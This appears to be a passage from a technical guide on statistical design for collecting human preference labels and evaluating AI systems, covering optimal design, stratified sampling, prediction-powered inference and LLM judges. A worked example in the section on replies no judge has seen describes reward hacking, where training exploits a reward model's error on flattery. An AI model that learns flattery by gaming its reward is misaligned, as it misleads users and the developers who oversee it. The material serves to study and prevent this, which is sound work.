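Some pools are too large to list. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) aim to learn one user's taste in images. A program builds a text prompt by choosing one of 100 phrases at each of five steps, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns the prompt into a picture. There are 10 billion possible prompts, too many to compute a weight for each.

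Schacht and colleagues build a prompt generator by optimising the probability of choosing each phrase at each step, which in this example takes only 500 numbers. They optimise several generators together so that the pictures they produce differ in informative ways. At each step the user sees one picture from every generator and picks a favourite. The generators don't change in response to these picks, so this is a fixed design for one judge who answers many questions in a single visit.

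How much information a pick gives depends on how likely each picture is to be picked, which the program doesn't know. Schacht and colleagues treat all the pictures as equally likely, so the design doesn't depend on the user's taste. But this overstates the information gained from a set with an obvious favourite. Their theory mainly covers features of single steps, whereas their experiments use features of the whole partial prompt.

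*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids the long list differently, by applying optimal design only to trajectories (complete attempts at a task) that the agent has already produced. A trajectory's feature vector is the sum of its steps' features, with later steps given less weight.

### How large the gains have been

The table shows how these designs compared with simpler choices in the researchers' tests. In the film-review experiments, the model learned to write positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human judges. The dialogue experiments used a public Anthropic data set of people's choices between replies.

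| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Simpler choice | Result for the designed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, invented scores | Bradley–Terry simulation | Uniform choice, or pairs drawn with the model's own probabilities | Smaller loss in $J$ than either |
| Schacht and colleagues, images | Simulated users and GPT-4.1-mini | Random queries | Fewer queries needed |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment classifier | Random pairs | Reward model more accurate with 250 labels than with 2,000 random ones |
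| Han and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment classifier | Arbitrary pairs, 175 labels each | Higher reward for the same KL divergence |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | Anthropic data; a reward model judged the outputs | Random pairs, 2,000 labels each | Trained model wins 60:40 |
| Han and colleagues, dialogue | Anthropic data; GPT-4.1 judged the outputs | First pairs in the data set, 80,400 or 96,480 labels each | Higher win rate |

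Han and colleagues show the size of their gains only in graphs. In the simulations, the design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on the true answer. Drawing pairs with the model's own probabilities did poorly, and in the simplest setting it barely improved with more labels. Developers commonly have the model write two replies and then label them, which also favours its most probable replies, so they risk the same problem.

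The film-review results are encouraging, but the judge was unusually reliable. In Das and colleagues' version, the classifier always picks the reply it scores higher, however small the difference. They also trained one language model using a reward model built from 500 selected labels and another using a reward model built from 2,000 random labels, and the first won 60:40. Han and colleagues repeated their film-review experiments with fresh prompts and replies, 30 times for choosing prompts and 80 times for choosing replies, so a lucky sample is unlikely to explain the improvement.

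For the dialogue experiment, Das and colleagues built a pool in which choosing pairs at random was likely to do badly. Of its 8,000 pairs, a reward model scored 4,500 as close calls and only 1,000 as having a large difference. The gain over random choice could be smaller on an ordinary pool.

Han and colleagues' dialogue experiment comes closest to real preference collection, but it has two weaknesses. The starting model had already been trained on the preferred reply from every pair in the pool, so it had learned from people's choices on pairs outside the labelling budget. The comparison group was also the first half of the data set. If the data set groups its examples by topic or source, that half isn't representative, and some of the gain may come from variety that a random sample would also have provided. GPT-4.1 judged 500 replies for each method and sampling temperature, so each win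 rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

None of the experiments in the table sent newly designed pairs to people. The closest evidence from live judges is Johnston and colleagues' study of critical-care policies. Selected questions did better than random ones in that study, but the selection was adaptive and nobody trained a model on the answers.

### Replies that no judge has seen

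Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including kinds of reply that were rare or absent when the judges answered. A design has good coverage if its pairs vary every feature that training might change. A reward model can be accurate on the whole pool even if the design lacks this coverage.

Suppose the current model's replies differ a lot in detail but very little in flattery. In each of 400 labelled pairs, the replies differ by one unit of detail and 0.1 units of flattery, and the more detailed reply is also the more flattering in half of the pairs. Judges give detail a weight of 1 and flattery a weight of −0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error is 0.11 for the estimated weight on detail but 1.13 for the weight on flattery, so the estimate for flattery has about a one-in-three chance of being positive.

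This problem does not show up in the pool. Suppose the estimate is 0.63, one standard error too high. A difference of 0.1 units in flattery then changes a reply's score by only 0.06, so the reward model still ranks the better reply first in every pair. But if training adds three units of flattery to replies, their scores rise by 1.9 while their true value falls by 1.5. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for this kind of failure, in which training exploits a weakness of the reward model.

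Choosing better pairs from the same pool wouldn't have helped, because no pair differs by more than 0.1 units in flattery. The guarantees don't rule the problem out either. Scheid and colleagues' guarantee covers only replies to the prompts in the pool. Han and colleagues assume that the model can be wrong only in ways that some pair in the pool could reveal, so if no pair varied flattery at all, they would be assuming that the model already treats flattery correctly. Their criterion can also weaken coverage, because it allocates fewer labels to features that vary little in the starting model's replies, and training may later push those features far outside their original range.

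The developer can address this most directly by broadening the pool, asking the model for deliberately flattering and unflattering versions of the same reply. If 40 of the 400 pairs have equal detail and differ by two units of flattery, the standard error for flattery falls from 1.13 to 0.18, and the chance of getting its sign wrong falls to about 0.2%. The standard error for detail rises only from 0.113 to 0.119.

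This works only if the developer suspects that flattery matters. The pure-exploration version of the basic algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* is more automatic. The agent draws random reward weights, which vary most in the directions that earlier queries covered least, and trains as if those weights were correct. It then produces trajectories that would otherwise be rare. The random draws don't depend on any answers, so a developer could build the entire pool this way before labelling starts. However, each draw needs its own training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model, and the features must still capture flattery in some form.

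Another remedy is to limit how far training moves the model. The model that maximises $J$ gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is its reward. Suppose 1% of the starting model's replies are very flattering and the reward model wrongly scores them 1.9 points above the rest. With $\beta = 1$, training raises their share to 6%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it raises their share to 99%. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would also hold a reply that really is 1.9 points better to 6%. Lee and colleagues mention other penalties, including one based on the chi-squared divergence, which earlier work proved can reduce this kind of over-optimisation.

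The developer can also label a second batch after training, using replies from the new model. In the flattery example, about 82% of judges would prefer an old reply to a new one that is three units more flattering and otherwise the same. Twenty such comparisons would almost certainly expose the mistake. Similarly, in the batched algorithm from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns from each batch of labels before it produces more trajectories. In the paper's experiments, this version performed about as well as the basic algorithm while using significantly fewer queries.

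A round of labeling after training adds the trained model's replies, which the first pool didn't contain. The early redesign that did harm in Mukherjee and colleagues' simulation chose again from the same pool. A developer with 400 judges can have 350 of them label pairs before training and keep 50 for the trained model's replies.

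## Choosing which AI behaviours to have judged in an evaluation

After training a system, a developer wants to know how often it behaves badly and whether it does so less often than the previous version. Suppose the system has produced 10,000 transcripts, each a record of a conversation or a task. Each of 200 human judges will read one transcript and say whether the system failed, and a second language model can cheaply judge all 10,000. The developer has to choose which 200 transcripts the human judges read and how to combine their answers with the model's.

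The failure rate here is the chance that a random judge calls a random transcript a failure. One answer per judge is enough to estimate it if the learner assigns judges to transcripts at random.

### Which transcripts people should read

In simple random sampling, every transcript has the same 2% chance of going to a judge. The estimated failure rate is the share of failures among the 200 answers. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

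In stratified sampling, the learner sorts the transcripts into groups, called strata, and then samples from each. The model judge's verdicts are a natural way to form the groups. Suppose the model judge flags 3,000 of 10,000 transcripts as failures, and people would call 2,500 of these failures, along with 500 of the 7,000 it didn't flag. The model judge then disagrees with people on 10% of transcripts, but its total is right because it wrongly flags as many transcripts as it misses. This is a good judge by human standards. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 agent transcripts they both labelled.

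With proportional allocation, people read 60 flagged and 140 unflagged transcripts. The learner weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the pool:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of transcripts in group $h$ and $\bar y_h$ is the share of failures among those that people read. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, because a simple random sample can include too many flagged transcripts by chance and a stratified one can't.

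The learner can also sample some groups more heavily than others. Neyman allocation gives the lowest standard error by making each group's number of labels proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the group. In the example, it moves only 17 labels to the flagged group and hardly changes the standard error.

It matters much more when failures are rare. Suppose the model judge flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, of which 150 are failures, and misses 50 failures among the rest. The true failure rate is then 2%.

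| How the learner chooses 200 transcripts | Standard error, 30% failures | Standard error, 2% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 3.2 points | 0.99 points |
| Stratified, proportional | 2.1 points | 0.88 points |
| Stratified, Neyman | 2.1 points | 0.65 points |

For rare failures, Neyman allocation selects 50 flagged and 150 unflagged transcripts for judging. The learner must then weight the answers, because each flagged transcript in the sample represents 10 in the pool and each unflagged one represents about 63. If people find 15 failures among the flagged transcripts and one among the unflagged, the estimated failure rate is (15 × 10 + 63) / 10,000 ≈ 2.1%. Without weights, it would be 16/200 = 8%.

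People also have about a 45% chance of finding no failures among the 150 unflagged transcripts. The usual formula would then give that group a standard error of zero, even though up to 2% of the group could be failures at 95% confidence. In that case, the learner should use an exact binomial limit for the group.

### Sampling by the model judge's uncertainty

If the model judge reports a probability of failure $p$ for each transcript, the learner can give each transcript its own chance of going to a person. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) makes this chance larger where the model is less certain. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lists two common measures of uncertainty, $2\min(p, 1-p)$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The learner scales the chosen measure so that the chances add up to 200. These chances are all set before any person answers, so the design is fixed. *Pro-Active Inference*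 instead updates the chances after every answer, so its procedure is adaptive.

The two measures lead to very different samples. A transcript with $p = 0.5$ is 50 times as likely to go to a person as one with $p = 0.01$ under the first measure, but only 5 times as likely under the second. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting transcript $i$ and $Y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the weighted estimate is

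$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of transcripts that people read. A failure that the model judge was confident wasn't one has a tiny $\pi_i$, so finding one can throw the estimate far off. The learner can limit this by choosing half the transcripts uniformly. No answer then gets more than twice the weight it would have in a simple random sample.

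In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's uncertainty can guide the choice of which answers people label. They used 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked against the cited evidence. For each system, they sorted 1,000 answers into ten groups by automatic score and simulated collecting 250 human labels. Setting each group's quota by the automatic judge's uncertainty, rather than in proportion to the group's size, reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

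The best result came from a system with five groups in which people's verdicts never varied, so the labels were more useful in other groups. In the worst case, the automatic judge was almost certain that the highest-scoring answers had support, so the rule cut that group's quota from 25 labels to 5, but people agreed for only 77% of those answers. The automatic judges were generally overconfident. Across 27 combinations of data and judge, making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

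Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, mix uncertainty-based and uniform sampling in a way that guarantees a result no worse than uniform sampling. But uniform sampling is easy to beat. When Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the method to their data, it beat its uniform counterpart for 18 of the 19 systems, but proportional stratified sampling for only four.

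Sampling proportionally from groups of transcripts with similar scores is therefore a sensible default. With 200 labels, the learner could form ten groups of 1,000 transcripts and send out 20 from each. When failures are rare, it is worth sampling the flagged transcripts somewhat more heavily. In the 2% example, sending out 30 flagged transcripts instead of the proportional 10 reduces the standard error from 0.88 to 0.67 points. That is nearly as good as the optimal split, and it leaves more labels for the unflagged group, where the model judge's mistakes are hardest to find.

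### The prediction-powered estimate

The learner can also use the model judge's verdicts after people have answered. Write $f$ for the model's verdict and $Y$ for a person's, with 1 for a failure. The true failure rate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f].$$

The first term is the failure rate according to the model judge, which the learner can estimate precisely from thousands of transcripts. The second is the average correction a person would make. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate it from the $n$ transcripts that people read and add it to the model's average over the other $N$:

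$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. Suppose the model judge flags 31% of the other 9,800 transcripts. Among the 200 that people read, it wrongly flags 12 and misses 8. The correction is (8 − 12) / 200 = −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 29%.

On average the estimate equals the true rate, even if the model judge is badly biased, because the correction removes the bias. The two parts come from separate transcripts, so their variances add:

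$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{PP}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}.$$

In the 30% example, the verdicts differ on 10% of transcripts without net bias. The correction for a single transcript is therefore 1 in 5% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.10. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{9{,}800} + \frac{0.10}{200}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 without the model judge. The learner would need about 400 human labels to reach 2.3 points by simple random sampling alone. A 95% interval is about 4.5 points either way instead of 6.4.

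The guarantee requires the model judge to be independent of the labelled sample. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 200 human answers, the measured correction will be too small. The developer should use separate labels to tune the instructions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about independence, and adds that the method remains valid when predictions are poor but doesn't improve efficiency.

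They can even reduce it. In the 2% example, the model judge wrongly flags 350 transcripts and misses 50, so the correction varies more than the human answers themselves do. The standard error rises from 0.99 points without the model judge to 1.4 with it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying every $f$ in the estimate by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 ignores the model judge and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is

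$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

This is about 0.29 for the 2% example and 0.75 for the 30% example, and the standard errors fall to 0.88 and 2.1 points. Proportional stratified sampling gave the same figures because, with yes-or-no verdicts, both methods remove only the variation that the verdicts explain.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight $\lambda$, so the learner can take $\lambda$ from an older evaluation. Estimating $\lambda$ from the current labels is more common, but adds noise when there are few labels.

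The same correction works with unequal sampling. The learner divides each $Y_i - f_i$ by $\pi_i$, sums the quotients, divides the sum by the pool size, and adds the result to the model judge's average over the whole pool.

### How much human labelling a model judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and model verdicts, a model judge can make each human label worth at most

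$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels, no matter how many transcripts the model judges. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the saving at most a factor of two, if the model judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds.

The limit of two applies when the model judge's disagreement rate is at least as high as the system's failure rate. In the 2% example, there are 200 failures and 400 disagreements, and both totals include the 50 failures that the model judge misses. The other 150 failures are correctly flagged, and the other 350 disagreements are false alarms. Whenever there are at least as many disagreements as failures, there are at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so at least half of the flags are wrong. When the verdicts are positively correlated, $\rho^2$ can't exceed the share of flags that are right, so it can't exceed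 one half.

The actual factor can be much lower. In the 2% example, $\rho^2$ is 0.21, so 200 labels are worth about 253. In the 30% example, the factor is about 2.4. The condition does not hold there, because the model judge agrees with people on 90% of transcripts and the system succeeds on only 70%. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for judges that make fewer mistakes than the system. For example, a judge that makes a third as many mistakes can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of six.

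Their theorem also requires that the estimator be unbiased, that the learner choose the labelled transcripts uniformly at random, and that the verdicts be yes or no. For verdicts that are probabilities, they prove a similar limit for the prediction-powered estimate but not for every method. The theorem does not cover unequal sampling. In the 2% example, Neyman allocation makes 200 labels worth about 467, a factor of 2.3, whereas a uniform sample could not have exceeded a factor of two.

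In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the best possible factor with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When judges gave probabilities instead, the factor also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how a judge compares with the system under test, so it still applies to a better judge if the system improves as well.

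Human labels are still needed when a model judge agrees closely with people. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of transcripts can still overestimate or underestimate the failure rate by as much as 10 percentage points. Adding more model judges helps less than adding independent ones would, because model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two to two and a half independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

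In recent work, Liu, Zou and colleagues also made the comparison with human labels alone stricter by asking how much a correction still adds when the learner has already used the scores for stratified sampling. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Without score groups, several corrections reduced it by 3.5% to 38% on their preference data. The two methods mostly use the same information, so a learner who stratifies finely can usually skip the correction. Too many groups can be harmful, though. With 100 labels for one preference data set, ten bins in each of four task categories left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels, and five bins worked better.

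A developer also has to consider what ratings cost. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), the benefit of mixing cheap and expensive ratings depends on how large and how unevenly spread the cheap rater's errors are, and on how much the expensive ratings vary. The expensive rater can be a model, such as one that is larger or reasons for longer.

### Finding out which of two systems is better

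To compare two systems, the learner should give both the same tasks and have people judge both results. Suppose each system fails 30% of the time and their outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.6. If each system gets a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is 6.5 percentage points. Using the same 100 tasks for both reduces it to 4.1 points, and either design needs 200 labels.

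The model judge helps less with this comparison than with a single failure rate. If it makes each label worth $\tau$ labels for a single rate, Li shows that its factor for the difference is

$$1 + (\tau - 1)\,\frac{1 - r}{1 - r_\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' outcomes and $r_\varepsilon$ is the correlation between the model judge's errors on them. With $\tau = 2.4$, $r = 0.6$ and unrelated errors, the factor is only about 1.6. In Li's tests on coding agents, a model judge narrowed the confidence interval for a paired comparison by just 5% when there were 80 labelled tasks, a saving of about one label in ten.

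This formula assumes that the model judge treats both systems alike. Li tested the assumption on 35 versions of a coding agent, using 250 software issues and three model judges. Automated tests determined whether each solution worked. The model judges' error rates depended on which version they were judging, and they accepted more failed solutions from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same issues. In 8 of 60 comparisons, a confidence interval based only on model verdicts indicated that the new version was better, although the automated tests couldn't establish a difference. The link between strength and false acceptance also appeared in eight versions of a second agent.

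A developer can measure the model judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct later verdicts if the rates still hold for the new outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the share of correct outputs the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds similar error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate. Li shows that these methods can fail badly when the rates come from an older version. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the old version's successes and 30% of its failures, a difference of 0.5. The new version is truly 2 points better, but its style also adds 3 undeserved points to its approval rate. The uncorrected verdicts give an improvement of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 points. The correction divides this by 0.5 and gives 8 points. In Li's data, reusing the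 old version's error rates increased the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The learner needs fresh human labels for every new version. It can re-score a fixed set of old outputs to check whether the judge has changed, but this doesn't test whether the judge is right about the new outputs.

### Fixed subsets and adaptive tests

The developer may also want to run fewer tasks, because running a large benchmark (a standard set of questions for AI systems) is expensive. Many researchers have tried to predict a system's full score from its results on a small subset of the questions, using older systems' results on the full set.

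*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one test, the older and newer models were random samples from the same collection. In the other, the older models were the weakest half and the newer models were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
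|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random subset | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random subset with regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets with regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| GP-IRT (clusters and question difficulty) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Random subset with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

For similar models, the regression produced most of the gain, and searching for a better subset added little. For stronger models, the regression tripled the error because it had learned from weak models. The corrected predictions in the last row use the same idea as the prediction-powered estimate, but with older models' results in place of a model judge's verdicts. Correcting the predictions was the only method that beat a random average in both tests, though its advantage with stronger models was modest.

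Zhang and colleagues write that averaging over randomly chosen questions beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their average errors support this for stronger models (3.1 with 100 random questions, against 4.0 for the best method with 50) but not for similar models (3.3 against 2.7).

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the system's earlier answers. It relies on item response theory, which gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$ (how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones). The chance of a correct answer is $P = 1/(1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)})$. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies such tests to safety benchmarks.

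1. Estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of older systems.
2. Start with a guess at the new system's ability.
3. Ask the unused question with the largest information, $a^2P(1-P)$, at the current estimate.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

A question provides little information if the system is almost certain to get it right or wrong, just as a comparison between two replies provides little if the judge is almost certain to prefer one of them. A fixed subset has to include questions of many difficulties because the learner doesn't know the system's ability in advance.

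In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of adaptive test ranked models more accurately than all the alternatives they tried, and that its results varied less from one stage of a model's training to the next. It was less of an improvement in accuracy over random questions scored with the same statistical model as the number of questions grew. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed subsets, so their results don't show how well an adaptive test works on unusually strong systems. An adaptive test carries a similar risk, though, because its estimates of question difficulty come from older systems. A question that was hard for those systems may be easy for a new one for reasons unrelated to the new system's general ability.

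Adaptive tests also estimate a system's ability rather than its failure rate. When questions are equally discriminating, an adaptive test mostly uses those that the system gets right about half the time, so strong and weak systems can get similar raw scores. The learner therefore has to compare estimated abilities, which depend on the statistical model being right. A developer who needs to report how often a system fails in ordinary use is better off with a random sample of ordinary requests. Adaptive tests are also more practical when a program grades the answers, since otherwise each step has to wait for a person.

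### When a model judge should still get a fixed set

When estimating a failure rate, the learner has little reason to use each verdict to choose the next query, even if the judge is a model that can be consulted repeatedly without tiring. If the budget covers judging all 10,000 transcripts, no selection is needed. Otherwise, a random sample with known selection probabilities keeps the weights simple and the estimate unbiased.

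Adapting can also make confidence intervals misleading. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a first batch of human labels to set the quotas for a second, limiting the changes so that a few odd answers would not have too much influence. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, compared with quotas based only on scores. But ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the pooled batches contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the adaptive quotas helped in only one of eight cases.

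A fixed set of tasks is also better for comparing two versions of a system, because a paired comparison requires both versions to do the same tasks. The learner should keep the model judge's version and instructions fixed too, because a change in the judge could otherwise look like a change in the system.

Asking a model judge the same question again averages out its random variation but not its consistent mistakes. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a standard randomness setting. Repeats help with those verdicts, but they don't correct a judge that always prefers longer replies. New transcripts and human labels are usually a better use of the budget.

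The case for adapting is stronger when the goal is to find the best few outputs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes a rule for this task that beat two non-adaptive approaches (comparing all outputs in turn and D-optimal design). Two standard adaptive methods did about as well when the judge could answer the same query more than once.

Adapting also makes sense when a developer is looking for failures to fix. After finding one harmful reply, the developer can try similar prompts and have the model judge check the results immediately. Group testing, described earlier, is another way to search for rare failures. But a targeted search gives a poor estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use, so the developer should keep transcripts from that search out of the random sample used to estimate the rate.

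## Testing the question set before it is sent, and checking the answers

An adaptive learner may notice after 50 answers that a question confuses people and change it, but a learner with a fixed design finds out only when all 400 answers are in. It therefore has to look for problems before sending the questions, and include some questions solely to reveal problems afterwards.

### Rehearsing with invented answers

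The easiest test is to run the simulation described earlier for estimating the number of queries, now with the actual list of queries and the planned analysis. This needs no judges. The learner should try several sets of invented scores, because a design can work well for one set and badly for another, and run the simulation about a thousand times for each.

It is better to find out how reliable the analysis is before paying the judges. In the running example, 400 judges are spread over all 190 pairs. If the 20 replies are equally good, the luckiest one still wins about 26 of its 40 comparisons, or 65%, so an analysis that announces a winner at 60% would almost always announce one. If one reply really does beat each of the others 60% of the time, it gets the most votes in only about 30% of runs with 400 judges, but in about three quarters of runs with 1,600.

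Simulation can also expose faults in the analysis. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments in which each item was clearly better than the one before. Maximum likelihood overestimated the differences on average because some pairs got unanimous answers, a problem described earlier. Deleting those pairs led to underestimates instead. A mild prior against very large differences removed most of the bias.

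The learner should then delete some of the invented answers. If a fifth of them (80 answers) go missing at random, the standard error of a score difference rises from 0.44 to 0.49, which is tolerable. But if judges skip long replies, and all 80 missing answers involve one of the four longest, the standard error for a comparison between two of those four rises to 0.64.

Random answers cause a different problem by making score differences look smaller. If a tenth of judges choose by coin flip, a true score difference of 1 looks like 0.89, and a difference of 2.94 (a 95-to-5 preference) looks like 2.25. More judges wouldn't correct this. The order of the replies stays the same, so the error matters mainly to a learner who wants to know how much better one reply is than another.

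A simulation can't reveal problems that its designer leaves out, such as a feature that no query varies or a question that judges misread.

### Trying the wording on people

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many of the answers used to train language models don't reflect stable preferences. People often give an opinion when they have none, and on unfamiliar questions they may form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

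Their evidence comes from two public data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated items on a 100-point scale. The researchers looked for similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical, and one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired harmfulness ratings were more than 30 points apart.

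These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their disagreeing ratings. Other readers might not consider all three pairs of requests equivalent. A person who wavers between 50 and 80 for a greeting may still be quite reliable at picking the better of two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

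They also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of this link may be an effect of the scale, though, because somebody who rates nearly everything above 95 can't produce a 15-point difference and so counts as both consistent and strict. Removing inconsistent judges could then mean removing lenient ones. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing inconsistent judges would improve a reward model.

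One objection is that a statistical model with enough noise terms could account for all of this. The reply is that different causes need different remedies. The learner should discard or downweight answers from people with no opinion, but should improve the question if answers depend on its wording.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far instructions and wording can steer answers. People learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then compared short routes. A route can be better because it collects more points or because it reflects better decisions, and these standards sometimes favour different routes. The table shows whether each change moved answers towards the intended standard, compared with a control group.

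| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards points collected | Towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave the same training, then switched to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question only | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards points collected. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where a route might lead. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards quality of decisions. The groups were small and each person gave many answers, so a few unusual people could explain some of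 the smaller effects.

Learners should tell judges what "better" means and check how judges understand it. In a pilot, a few judges answer the questions and explain their answers. If 20% of judges would misread a question, a pilot with ten judges has an 89% chance of including at least one who does. A pilot is much worse at measuring small effects, because even with 50 judges for each of two wordings, the difference between the results has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

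Pilot judges shouldn't take part in the main collection, because they have already seen the material and discussed it. The learner should also leave their answers out of the results, since it may have rewritten the questions in response to them.

### Repeating a query or asking a new one

Suppose a learner can collect 200 answers to estimate how often an AI system fails, and the true rate is 30%. A single answer has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Some of this comes from differences between transcripts and some from judges who disagree about the same transcript. Say these parts are 0.11 and 0.10. If $k$ randomly chosen transcripts each go to $r$ judges, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

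$$\frac{0.11}{k} + \frac{0.10}{kr}.$$

| Transcripts | Judges per transcript | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5.7 points |

All three designs use 200 answers, so the second term is the same in each, but using more transcripts reduces the first term. New transcripts are therefore better for estimating an average, unless they are expensive. If producing a transcript costs $c$ times as much as judging it, the best number of judges per transcript is about $\sqrt{0.10\,c/0.11}$. This is about three when $c$ is ten, as it might be for a long agent task.

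Repeats are more useful when the decision concerns one particular item. If each judge has a 70% chance of being right about a transcript, independently of the others, the majority of five judges is right 84% of the time.

Second judgments are also the only way to find out how much judges disagree about the same transcript. If the learner uses 160 transcripts and sends 40 of them to a second judge, the standard error of the failure rate rises only from 3.2 to 3.5 points.

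Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that unusual judges were harder to detect when each person made few repeats, and recommend at least three repetitions of each comparison. Repetition isn't possible if each judge answers only once.

### Checks inside the question set

For comparisons, the learner should vary which reply comes first. If the list always put the lower-numbered reply first, a habit of choosing the first reply would make reply 1 look better than it is. With random order, the habit shows up as a share different from 50%. If 224 of 400 judges choose the first reply, the share is 56%, which is 2.4 standard errors above 50%. The learner can then add a term $b$ for position to the Bradley–Terry model:

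$$P(\text{first reply } i \text{ preferred to second reply } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+b)}}.$$

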